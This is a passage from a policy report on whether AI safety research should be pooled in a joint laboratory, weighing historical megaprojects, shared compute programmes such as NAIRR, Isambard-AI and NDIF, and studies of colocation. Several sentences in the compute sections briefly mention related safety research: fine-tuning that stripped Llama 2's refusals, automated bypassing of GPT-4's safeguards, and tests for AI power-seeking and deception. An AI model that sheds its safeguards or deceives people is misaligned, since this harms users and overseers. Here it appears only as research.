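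ITER has also improved while keeping in-kind supply, evidently helped by better management. Barabaschi (2025) credits a reorganisation, changes to major contracts, repairs and better relations with the regulator. Workers installed the sixth of the nine sector modules in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in November (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026).

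When members contribute parts instead of money, it is hard for a project to do without any one of them. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. A joint AI laboratory would avoid most of this dependence if it bought its own chips with cash rather than relying on each member to supply a different piece of a single computer.

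ITER's other risk is its commitment to one design. Private fusion companies are trying a much wider range. Some are building smaller tokamaks, and others are working on stellarators, which confine the plasma with twisted magnets. Helion plans to fire two rings of plasma into each other, General Fusion plans to compress plasma mechanically, and several firms plan to use lasers. None has a working power plant, and most of these designs may fail. But a fundamental flaw in the tokamak would not stop all of them, and newcomers can use technology that became available after ITER's members had settled on their design, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems is doing by building its compact tokamak around a newer kind of superconducting magnet.

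So concentrating public money in one reactor did not stop others from trying different designs. But they needed their own investors or government programmes, and for decades there was little private money for fusion. The EU's new fusion strategy, which the Commission published on 2 December 2026, does not favour any one approach.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy launched it in 1990, and it took 13 years and cost about $3 billion in 1991 prices. Laboratories in six countries eventually did the sequencing, each responsible for certain stretches of DNA. Britain's Sanger Centre, for example, initially took on one-sixth of the genome.

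The project centralised the goal and the rules but not the staff or the machines. Funding agencies and the heads of the sequencing centres decided who would do what. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, they agreed that centres would put new sequence data online within a day, for anyone to use. John Sulston and Robert Waterston had tried this kind of sharing in their earlier work on the DNA of a small worm. It let other laboratories spot errors early and helped centres avoid sequencing the same stretch by accident.

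In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a private competitor, soon named Celera, which planned to finish in 2001, four years ahead of the public deadline. Celera also used a different method from the public centres, which first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew and then sequenced each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, sequenced millions of random fragments and relied on computers to put them in order.

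The public project sped up. Within days of Celera's launch, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, increased its funding so that the Sanger Centre could sequence a third of the genome, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. Later that year, the project's leaders promised a working draft by the end of 2001 and moved the final deadline from 2005 to 2003, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. They then moved the draft's deadline forward too. In *The Common Thread* (2002), Sulston, the Sanger Centre's former director, recalls that this surprised Celera because its own target was still 2001.

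Talks about combining the two efforts collapsed in March 2000 over commercial ownership. By then the public project had sequenced more than twice as many letters as Celera, according to the Sanger Centre's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000). The rivals announced their drafts together that June and published separate papers in February 2001. The public project completed its final version in 2003, on its revised schedule.

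Competition from Celera probably brought the draft genome forward, but other things helped. The Wellcome Trust was already considering the Sanger Centre's request for more money when news of Celera broke, and better sequencing machines made everyone faster. In 2001 the *New York Times* judged the rivalry "enormously beneficial overall", according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. Philip Green, a genome scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed, warning in The Scientist's *Public-private genome debate resurfaces* that competition can encourage shortcuts that compromise the final result.

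Green also disputed Celera's claim to have assembled the genome by its own method. Celera had combined the public project's data with its own, and Waterston and others argued that it could not have assembled the genome without the public data. Celera's scientists replied that this analysis rested on false assumptions. If the critics were right, the two sequences were less independent than they looked, and their agreement was weaker evidence that both were correct. The open-data rule reduced duplicated work but made independent checks harder, because a competitor could use results that it might otherwise have tested.

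The case also shows that a joint project can benefit from an outside rival even when it is well organised. The public centres shared a goal and coordinated well, but they brought their deadline forward only after a rival threatened to finish first. A joint safety laboratory that absorbed every other group would have no such rival.

### The Manhattan Project

In 1942 American scientists knew of two materials that might fuel an atomic bomb. One was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that they would have to separate from the nearly identical common form, a process called enrichment. The other was plutonium, which they would have to make in nuclear reactors, and nobody had yet built a working reactor. The US Army took control of the work that year and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion by the end of the war and employed well over 600,000 people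 in all, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*.

Few research projects have had a more centralised goal or budget than the Manhattan Project. Groves and his scientific advisers decided what it would make and who would make it, and secrecy rules kept most workers from knowing what other sites did. Yet the project paid for several methods of producing bomb material at once. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* describes three methods of uranium enrichment running alongside the plutonium work, with research and production at more than 30 sites in the United States, Britain and Canada.

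That variety had begun before the Army arrived. In early 1942 Harold Urey's laboratory at Columbia University was studying gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier, and centrifuges, which spin it. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley was separating uranium with magnets, and Arthur Compton's group in Chicago was working on plutonium (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). Enrico Fermi's move to Chicago in April brought all the reactor research into one laboratory. The government therefore concentrated the people working on a single method while keeping rival methods apart.

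Backing only the centrifuge would have been a mistake. Many scientists first thought it was the best hope, and it received much of the early money, according to *Early Uranium Research*, an American government history. By late 1942 engineers had found centrifuges so hard to build that the project dropped them. It went ahead with magnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and plutonium, and later added thermal diffusion.

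The methods turned out to complement one another. In 1945 the thermal plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gaseous diffusion plant enriched it further, and the magnetic plant completed the enrichment. No plant alone would have produced enough material by that summer. The Hiroshima bomb used this uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, also benefited from having a second bomb design under study at the same site. Its designers first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they learned that plutonium from the production reactors would start to react too early for this to work. A small group had already been studying implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the staff around it. Moving staff to the new design was easier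 because they shared a site and a commander.

These events show that a central body can run parallel research, even on a vast scale. Nelson's analysis supports trying several approaches in the cheap early stage and one in the expensive final stage, but the Manhattan Project built rival factories even in the final stage. The gaseous diffusion and magnetic plants each cost about half a billion dollars. The government accepted the expense because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and few peacetime funders would spend so much on backup methods.

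Central command also closed off options. In 1942 the Manhattan Project abandoned the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Dropping it was probably right given the wartime deadline, since engineers needed many more years to make it practical. But its later success depended on people outside the project continuing to develop it. A safety laboratory that controlled most of the field's money could end a promising line of work for equally sensible reasons, and there might be nobody outside to continue it.

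### Was the trouble shared hardware, a shared site or a single agenda?

| Project | What it centralised | Who chose the questions | Budget | Timetable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | Money and research plan | Three leaders at first, a larger board from 2015 | €607m of a planned €1bn | 2013–2023 | No whole-brain simulation, but an atlas and a shared platform |
| ITER | One reactor, one design, one site | Member governments | No agreed total; Europe's share is €25.8bn | Experiments planned for 2020, now 2034 | Unfinished |
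| Human Genome Project | Goal and data rules | Funding agencies and heads of centres | About $3bn in 1991 prices | 1990–2003, two years early | Complete by the standards of the time |
| Manhattan Project | Command, money and goal | The Army and its scientific advisers | About $2bn at the time | 1942–1945 | Two types of bomb |

Shared location caused little of the trouble in any of these projects. The Human Brain Project's scientists were spread across more than a hundred institutions during their bitter dispute. ITER is assembling its reactor on one site, but many of its difficulties began in distant factories. At Los Alamos, working in one place seems to have helped. However, none of the four gathered a whole field onto one campus where researchers then came to think alike, so they provide little evidence about that risk.

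Shared hardware caused serious difficulty only at ITER, whose one enormous machine cannot operate until it is complete. Computing centres largely avoid this problem because they can grow in stages. The shared computing tools were the most popular part of the Human Brain Project. Even Peter Dayan, a member of the mediation committee, and Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the protest letter, supported that part.

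A single agenda is a more likely cause of the Human Brain Project's problems, although the Genome and Manhattan projects also had one and succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent attribute the difference to the task. The Genome Project's goal was well defined and the obstacles were mostly technical, whereas neuroscientists did not agree on what it would mean to understand the brain. A central plan may work well when everyone accepts the goal and can tell when they have reached it. The Manhattan Project's leaders also insisted on the goal, a bomb, but not on a single way to make the fuel. The Human Brain Project's leaders tried to settle the goal, the method and the distribution of money themselves, although neuroscientists disagreed about all three.

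The Graphene Flagship, a project to find uses for a very thin form of carbon, won the same European competition as the Human Brain Project and was promised the same budget. It was a loose network, with the leaders of all its subprojects on the executive board, and it had no comparable revolt. Its structure may explain the difference, but its subject may also have been easier to agree on because it was an engineering project.

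The American BRAIN Initiative covered the same subject as the Human Brain Project and met similar scepticism when President Obama announced it in 2013. The National Institutes of Health responded by asking 15 experts to spend a year planning the programme with other scientists in public workshops, and then had many teams compete for grants. By 2015 it had avoided a split. The comparison suggests that the Human Brain Project's governance was at fault, and not just the difficulty of neuroscience or the rules of European funding. It is better evidence about how to avoid a revolt than about how to make discoveries faster.

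AI safety as a whole has no accepted theory, so it resembles neuroscience in 2013 more than genome sequencing. But some parts are more like sequencing. Running an agreed set of tests on every new frontier model, for example, is a large job that many centres could divide under common rules. A joint laboratory could organise that work centrally without also deciding which theory of alignment everyone should pursue.

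### What four famous projects leave out

All four projects are famous, and fame is a poor basis for choosing a sample. They also differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of their structure. The Manhattan Project had wartime powers and almost unlimited money, ITER needed components that no factory had ever made, and the Genome Project had a task that machines could increasingly automate. With only four projects and at least five things to centralise, almost any theory about structure will fit some of the projects.

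The sample also omits joint projects that never began. In the competition that the Human Brain Project won, four of the six finalists lost, and nobody knows whether they would have done better. Other proposals fail earlier, when governments cannot agree on a site or a budget, though scientists may have spent years planning them. Looking only at projects that started therefore makes joint research seem easier to arrange than it is.

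We also can't compare the Human Brain Project with small independent groups given the same money. Its critics wanted the European Commission to spend that money on grants for individual investigators if reform failed, but the Commission kept the project. Nobody can say how much more or less European neuroscientists would have learned by choosing their own questions.

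## Can computing hardware be pooled while researchers stay where they are?

Researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union already share computers built for AI. They apply for time on a machine, connect over the internet and keep working at their own university or company. Whether this would be enough for AI safety research depends on how the operators divide the time and which models researchers can access through the machines.

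### From application to results

Britain's AI Research Resource, a pair of public supercomputers, held a typical competition in the summer of 2026. It offered up to 8 million GPU hours on the larger machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol. A GPU is the kind of processor that AI models run on, and a GPU hour is one of them working for an hour. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, to use over six or 12 months. The government's guidance, *AI open access call*, sets out these steps:

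1. A researcher submits a proposal through an online portal, giving the hours needed and showing that the work depends on them.
2. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, checks that the applicant is eligible and the topic is in scope.
3. Applicants review one another's proposals, up to five each. They come from separate pools, so nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. Anyone who misses the reviewing deadline is out.
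4. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has first claim on the hours, and a partial lottery helps to decide which middle-tier projects get the rest.
5. The winners log in and run their programs remotely.

The competition awarded computing time but no money. A winning group still has to find money for salaries elsewhere, so its university or funder keeps some say over what it studies.

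EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, has a quicker procedure for scientists. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), researchers can apply at any time, and reviewers assess proposals about every two months. Technical staff check that each project suits the machine, and outside experts judge its merit. Successful applicants get access within a month and keep it for six months.

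Once researchers have access, scheduling software puts their jobs in a queue. Support staff help them both before and after they get access. IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing centre, advises applicants on which scheme to choose and how to plan their use of the machine, according to its *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. Such help could matter a great deal to a small safety group without engineers.

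Operators also have to keep users out of one another's files. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes how the British portal automatically sets up each project's accounts, storage and permissions. The company that supplied Isambard-AI has outlined plans for closed workspaces, called "Trusted Research Environments", for sensitive data. A joint laboratory that held a frontier model's weights would need much stronger protection.

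### Five current programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) shares computers and other resources owned by universities, federal agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024. NSF, the American science funding agency that leads it, counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego, which will run a national portal and train users. One of the shared machines, DeltaAI in Illinois, has 152 nodes with four processors each, and NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 132 of the nodes for NSF and NAIRR users.

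EuroHPC oversees 19 "AI factories" and 13 smaller "antennas", which offer free support to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). A presentation by EU Space (2026) puts the investment in these factories and the supercomputers behind them at about €10 billion for 2021–2027. The much larger gigafactories will instead be built and run by consortia, and EuroHPC and several member states will jointly buy computing time on them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A joint safety laboratory could buy computing time in the same way, so it would not need to keep a machine of its own in use.

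Isambard-AI cost £225 million, and every call for access has attracted more requests than the machine could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The government plans to expand the national AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, at least twentyfold by 2030, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

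The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a far smaller cluster solely for safety research. The centre once advertised 256 processors, but its current documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists 80. New outside users must hold a safety research grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, according to the centre's *Compute Cluster*.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University in Boston runs with NSF money, shares models as well as processors. It keeps large models with public weights running on a supercomputer in Illinois, and researchers send in experiments to run on those models. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that users need an American affiliation or collaborator.

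| Programme | Processors | Use so far | Who has access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | 528 on DeltaAI, plus other providers' machines | About 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years | Researchers and educators in the US | Bruch; NCSA |
| EuroHPC's AI factories | About 25,000 expected in each of the largest | Opening gradually during 2026 | Start-ups and small firms first; scientists have their own calls | EU Space |
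| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | About 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year | Researchers, firms and public bodies in the UK | *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*; University of Bristol |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | 80 | Dozens of papers | Safety researchers with approved projects | Center for AI Safety |
| NDIF | Part of the Delta supercomputer | 32 papers | Researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator | NDIF |

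None of these five is a joint laboratory for AI safety. Four serve mainly one country, and the only one devoted to safety has only 80 processors. Running nonstop for a year, they would supply about 700,000 processor-hours, half of what a single project could request in the British competition.

### Which research can share a machine?

Suppose several countries buy a cluster of 10,000 processors. In constant use, it would supply 10,000 × 24 × 365, or 87.6 million, processor-hours a year. The smallest project the British competition allowed was 50,000 processor-hours, or about 11 processors running day and night for six months. The cluster could serve 1,752 such projects a year in constant use, or about 1,400 at 80% use, which allows for repairs and gaps between jobs.

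Suppose one team wants the whole cluster for 90 days to train a large model. That would use 21.6 million hours of computing time, as much as 432 of the smaller projects combined.

| Use of the cluster | Processor-hours | Share of a year's supply | How many fit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project of 50,000 hours | 50,000 | 0.06% | 1,752 |
| The largest project in the British competition | 1.4 million | 1.6% | 62 |
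| One 90-day training run on every processor | 21.6 million | 25% | 4 |
| Two such runs, with and without a new safety method | 43.2 million | 49% | 2 |

Much safety research falls in the first two rows. Testing a finished model means running it, which takes far less computing than training it. Interpretability researchers also work mostly on models that others have trained. Even retraining can be cheap if it only adjusts an existing model. One project on the Center for AI Safety's cluster showed that a few hundred dollars of further training could make Meta's Llama 2 comply with almost all the harmful requests it was supposed to refuse. Hundreds of groups could do such work on one machine while each pursued its own question.

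The projects in the last two rows would take up much more of the cluster's time. Comparing two large models, one trained with a safety method from the start and one without, would use half the cluster's year and displace 864 smaller projects. A single run could be spread over 360 days on a quarter of the processors, leaving the other 7,500 free, but it would use at least as many processor-hours as a faster run.

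The shared cluster would also be small compared with the companies' clusters. A 90-day run on 100,000 processors takes 216 million processor-hours, which would occupy the whole shared cluster for about two and a half years. Many groups could use the cluster to study existing models, but they could not repeat the companies' largest training runs. A laboratory that wanted to do that would need a much bigger budget. Even then, as with Nelson's prototypes, it could fund many approaches at the cheap stage but perhaps only one or two at the expensive stage.

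### Does wider access widen research?

The operators' accounts suggest that people use shared machines for very different things. Examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include identifying crop pests, planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer and testing whether AI models can untie knots. A team in Louisiana investigated whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The Center for AI Safety's list of papers includes work on an automated way to bypass GPT-4's safeguards, a lie detector for language models, and a set of tests for whether AI systems seek power or deceive. The academics it supports work at universities in at least five countries.

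These lists come from organisations that want their programmes to continue, and they don't compare recipients with similar applicants who got no computing time. Applicants who win time probably had better proposals than those who don't, so they might have produced more even without it. The British lottery could eventually allow a fairer test, because chance partly decides which middle-tier projects of similar quality get time. Researchers could compare what the winners and losers publish.

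Economists have studied what happened when other research resources became cheaper. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) looked at Landsat, an American programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. Between 1985 and 1995 a private organisation ran it, charged $4,400 per image and barred scientists from sharing images. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. Six images would have cost a research team $26,400 before the change and at most $15,000 after it, since colleagues could share any they already had.

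Nagaraj and colleagues collected about 24,000 papers that used or mentioned Landsat. Scientific publishing was growing anyway, so they compared different parts of the Earth's surface rather than only counting papers before and after 1995. They divided the surface into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with few good images, while others had plenty. If poor access had been holding research back, the well-photographed blocks should have gained more from the 1995 change, and they did. Relative to the other blocks, the number of papers about them roughly tripled and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold.

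Research also became more varied. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most. Those who started using Landsat after 1995 tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics. One paper from China, for example, used the images to study a disease that freshwater snails spread in Sichuan.

The Landsat study is good evidence that cheaper access can increase the amount and variety of research. But any number of scientists can use the same satellite image, unlike a processor-hour, so the result applies more directly to publishing a model's weights than to sharing a computer. A shared computer will widen research in the same way only if it has enough capacity for new users, and Isambard-AI has had to turn applicants away.

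*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) found that joining BITNET, an early computer network that let academics exchange email and data files, increased collaboration between universities by about 40% on average. Three American institutions had joined by the end of 1981 and 225 by 1990. The study used 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991 to identify which of 270 universities had written papers together. It compared pairs of universities that had both joined the network with pairs in which at least one had not.

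Medium-ranked universities gained the most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide up tasks. For example, a leading university might run an experiment on expensive equipment and send the data to another university for analysis. Supporters of pooled hardware hope for a similar division of work.

The same study found that these pairs gained most when the two universities were near each other, so the network seems to have worked best for people who could also meet. The study measured who worked together, not whether they tried a wider range of ideas. In Zollman's simulations, better communication sometimes led researchers to abandon a good idea too early, and more collaboration could have the same effect.

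### Who decides what runs?

When researchers want more time on a shared computer than is available, an allocation committee or some other process has to choose between their projects. Such a committee can centralise the research agenda even if every researcher stays at their own institution.

The British competition had six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Reviewers scored proposals partly on how well they fitted these areas. AI safety was not one of them, although a safety group might have qualified under AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms and software. UKRI has also offered up to 10,000 hours through a separate scheme that has no priority areas. Safety researchers use Isambard-AI, but for the largest allocations they had to present their work as something else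 or compete at a disadvantage.

Other rules favour established researchers. In the British competition, academics leading a project had to be lecturers or above, and applicants gained marks for having used such processors before. The government can also pause any project to make room for urgent national work.

The Center for AI Safety steers research in a different direction through its *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, which limit the cluster to safety projects that its staff have approved in advance. The centre is particularly interested in transparency and in making language models resist deliberate attacks. It excludes work that makes models safer only by making them more capable, which is reasonable because it does not want to speed up the technology whose risks it studies. But safety researchers disagree about where safety ends and capability begins, and the centre's staff decide this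 for the cluster.

Even the rules for sharing the cluster influence what people study. Its software stops jobs after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and it gives lower priority to jobs that need many processors. Researchers report progress three times a year, after the deadlines for the main AI conferences, and staff consider a team's earlier output when the team asks for more time. These rules are reasonable for a small, busy machine, but they favour projects that produce a paper quickly, and an approach that needs three years of preparation would be hard to fit in.

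An unusual project is more likely to get computing time if researchers can apply to several committees. Suppose each committee has a 20% chance of approving it. If three committees judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The advantage shrinks if all three use the same criteria or consult the same experts. Pooled hardware would therefore support a wider variety of research if it added to the computers that researchers can already apply to use. If governments closed their national programmes to pay for it, researchers whose project the joint committee rejected might have nowhere else to apply.

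When applicants review one another's proposals, as in the British scheme, many people have a say in the choice, but they may favour ideas that are currently popular in their field. A lottery protects unpopular ideas better, but in Britain a proposal must pass the reviewers before it can enter the draw.

### Studying a model without holding its weights

Interpretability researchers need to see and change what happens inside a model while it runs. A company's ordinary interface does not allow this, so until recently they usually needed the model's weights and enough hardware to load them.

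The hardware alone is a serious obstacle. A model with 530 billion parameters, or weights, needs about a terabyte of processor memory just to run, spread over several machines. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that most researchers were studying weak models even when much better ones had public weights. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the best public models scored above 70%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date, but the largest models are still expensive to run.

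NDIF's answer is to move the experiment to the model. It works like this:

1. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, stating which values inside the model to record or change, and at what point in its calculations.
2. Software called NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs a copy of the model that is already loaded, and carries out the researcher's operations between the model's own steps.
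4. The researcher receives only the values that the program asked to save.

In one demonstration, the researchers gave a small Llama model the words "The truth is the" and raised the activity of three of its neurons. This reversed the meaning of the model's answer, which might become "lie" instead of "truth".

Many people can use the same loaded model on NDIF at once, since each experiment's changes are temporary and don't affect anyone else's. Anthropic has an internal system for similar work, but it lets researchers run any code, so each of them needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF restricts the code researchers can run, which makes sharing safer and cheaper. In tests of a standard interpretability experiment, NDIF was faster than loading the model on a researcher's own supercomputer allocation for models with about three billion parameters or more.

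This is probably the clearest example of pooling hardware while researchers stay where they are. The operator chooses which models to host and keeps them running, and the researchers choose what to ask. It also lets researchers study a model's internals without possessing its weights, although the two usually go together.

But NDIF hosts only models whose weights are already public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a company could technically offer the same service for a private model without sharing the weights, and they encourage companies to do so. A company might still refuse, for the same reasons it guards the weights. If it agreed, it would probably limit what outsiders could retrieve, which would rule out some experiments. A joint laboratory that negotiated access for everyone and vetted the users would also decide who could study the most important models.

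### Training one model at several sites

Pooled hardware can be spread across several locations. Independent projects can run at different sites, as they do on CERN's computing grid. Training a single large model across sites is harder, because the processors constantly exchange results and connections between cities are slower than those within a data centre.

Engineers can reduce the traffic between sites by having each site train its own copy of the model on part of the data and combining the copies from time to time. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that newer methods often need up to 500 times less synchronisation than older ones. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute computers and nobody is in charge.

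Distributed training was in commercial use by 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither company has published the distances between its centres. Decentralised training was far behind. Start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters using processors on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. In one of these runs, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The models performed worse than others of their size and had about a fortieth as many parameters as the largest Llama model of the time. Kryś and colleagues could not say whether the gap would close.

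Distributed training is the more relevant kind for a joint laboratory. Several countries could keep their own computing centres and link them for an occasional large run, so they would not have to agree on where to build a single site. They would still need as many processors in total, and every centre would have to reserve its share for the same months. Kryś and colleagues add that post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of data, is particularly well suited to scattered computers. Much alignment research concerns this stage, so safety researchers may need a single large site less often than the companies that build models.

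## What is gained by bringing researchers together?

The case for bringing safety researchers to one site is that research depends on skills people rarely write down and on unplanned conversations. Shared computers let researchers work remotely but do not help them meet. A single site might also be easier to guard.

### A laser that nobody could build from written instructions

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot fully explain, or do not think to mention. In the classic study of it in science, *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was not large, its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

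By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all of them and found nobody who had succeeded using only written sources, even when these included unpublished reports. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had recruited someone from one.

One obstacle was the length of the lead to the top electrode. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* that a builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

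Some of what the articles left out could have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article proves you have built the device, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Personal contact did not always help either. One laboratory thought it had to machine the electrodes very precisely, and found this impossible. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly into shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

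AI safety researchers can write down more than the laser builders could. If a group publishes its code, data and model weights, others can run the same experiment. But they may still not know which approaches the group tried and dropped, or how to tell a real pattern inside a model from one produced by the method. A newcomer would probably learn these things faster by working alongside someone experienced.

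That does not require everyone to move to one site. Only four of the 12 main transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) examined a measurement that laboratories had struggled to repeat. Collins stressed personal contact and trust, but also suggested that a little more detail in experimental reports would make results easier to reproduce.

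### The Paris laboratories that had to move

Laboratories that are close together often work together, but they may have chosen to be close for that reason. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) examines a case where laboratories had little say in where they went. From 1997, the Jussieu university campus in Paris had to remove asbestos from its buildings, and laboratories moved, often at short notice. In the data, the moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. Catalini compared each pair's record before and after its move, using the other pairs to account for general trends.

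| Outcome | Laboratories that came to share a building | Laboratories that moved apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working together | 3.5 times more likely | No significant change |
| Literature they cited | Became more alike | Became less alike |
| Joint papers in the most-cited quarter | More | Fewer |

In a typical year, only about 0.4% of pairs of laboratories published together. Sharing a building raised that chance by about 1.5 percentage points, but the increase took at least two years to appear. It came mainly from laboratories that had worked on different topics and were unlikely to meet at the same conferences.

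Catalini concludes that proximity mainly helps researchers find collaborators. Once they know each other, they can often continue working together from a distance. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, also judges that proximity matters much more for starting a working relationship than for maintaining it. However, the estimate for separated laboratories is imprecise, and there were signs that laboratories in similar fields worked together less after moving apart.

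The neighbours' research also became more alike. They increasingly cited the same literature, even in papers they did not write together, while the research of separated laboratories became less alike. This is the strongest evidence that sharing a site can make research less varied even when nobody orders it. Catalini did not show that the convergence made the research worse, and some of it may reflect people learning about useful work next door. But in AI safety, such convergence would raise the risk of correlated failure.

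### Research around a new synchrotron

Diamond Light Source, near Oxford, is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine that produces intense X-rays for studying materials and proteins. The British government could have built it near Manchester, and the economists Christian Helmers and Henry Overman (2017) used that rejected site as a comparison. They found that the £380 million machine created a highly local cluster of related research. In What Works Growth's *Where top science gets done*, they report that the increase in research came from new scientists, not from existing ones moving to the area.

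A joint laboratory could therefore build a local research community, but it might have to train or recruit newcomers because it could not count on established researchers to follow the equipment. Growth around Oxford also does not prove that Britain did more research overall, because some of that research might have happened near Manchester if the machine had gone there.

Most of the people who use Diamond don't work for it. Harwell Campus' *Diamond Light Source* lists more than 14,000 researchers and about 700 staff. The researchers compete for time on the machine and pay nothing if they publish their results. Diamond's machine is in a fixed location, but researchers can use AI chips over a network, so shared equipment gives AI safety researchers less reason to gather.

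### Do remote teams have fewer new ideas?

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) compared teams in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Papers by teams in one city had a 28% chance of scoring above zero on the disruption index, the measure used in the research on team size. The chance was 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

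Most of that gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues allowed for differences in field, period, team size and the researchers themselves. Teams in one city then had a 20.4% chance of producing a disruptive paper, compared with 19.5% for remote teams, a difference of nine papers in every 1,000. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called the effect "embarrassingly small for such a lot of effort" and too small to act on.

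Even the small effect may partly come from the index's sensitivity to long reference lists, which Huang and Xie criticised. Lin and colleagues do not mention controlling for the length of the list. They did get similar results with other measures, such as whether a paper introduced a new scientific concept. But they left out conference papers, so they missed much AI research.

Lin and colleagues' evidence on who does what is more useful because it does not depend on citations. They collected authors' descriptions of their own contributions to 89,575 papers. When the same scientists switched from a local team to a remote one, the share who helped to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the share who performed experiments hardly changed.

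Junior researchers may lose the most from working remotely. In local teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however much their citation records differed. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% for authors with equal records to 23% for those with the most unequal ones. Part of the difference may arise because local teams include more students working with their supervisors. Still, a new field such as AI safety has many newcomers to train, and remote work may leave them running other people's experiments.

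The sociologist James Evans told Axios that there is "a huge premium that comes with creativity on site" (*Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas*, 2023). This is compatible with his advice that funders back small and disconnected efforts, because each team could work together in one place while the teams stayed separate.

### Have better tools changed the result?

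Video calls and shared documents have improved greatly since 1960, when Lin and colleagues' data begin. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found that the disadvantage of remote work had disappeared. It compared papers by teams that published together more than once, before and after their members split between institutions. On average, a split reduced the chance of a highly disruptive paper by 0.6 percentage points, from about 10%, but the effect was negative only until 2010. After 2015, the remote teams did slightly better.

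Chen and colleagues credit tools such as Zoom and Google Drive. Their finding that splitting up did less harm where broadband was more common supports this, though the result was only weakly significant. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report that the disadvantage of splitting up held in every period. Carl Benedikt Frey worked on both studies, and both used the same database.

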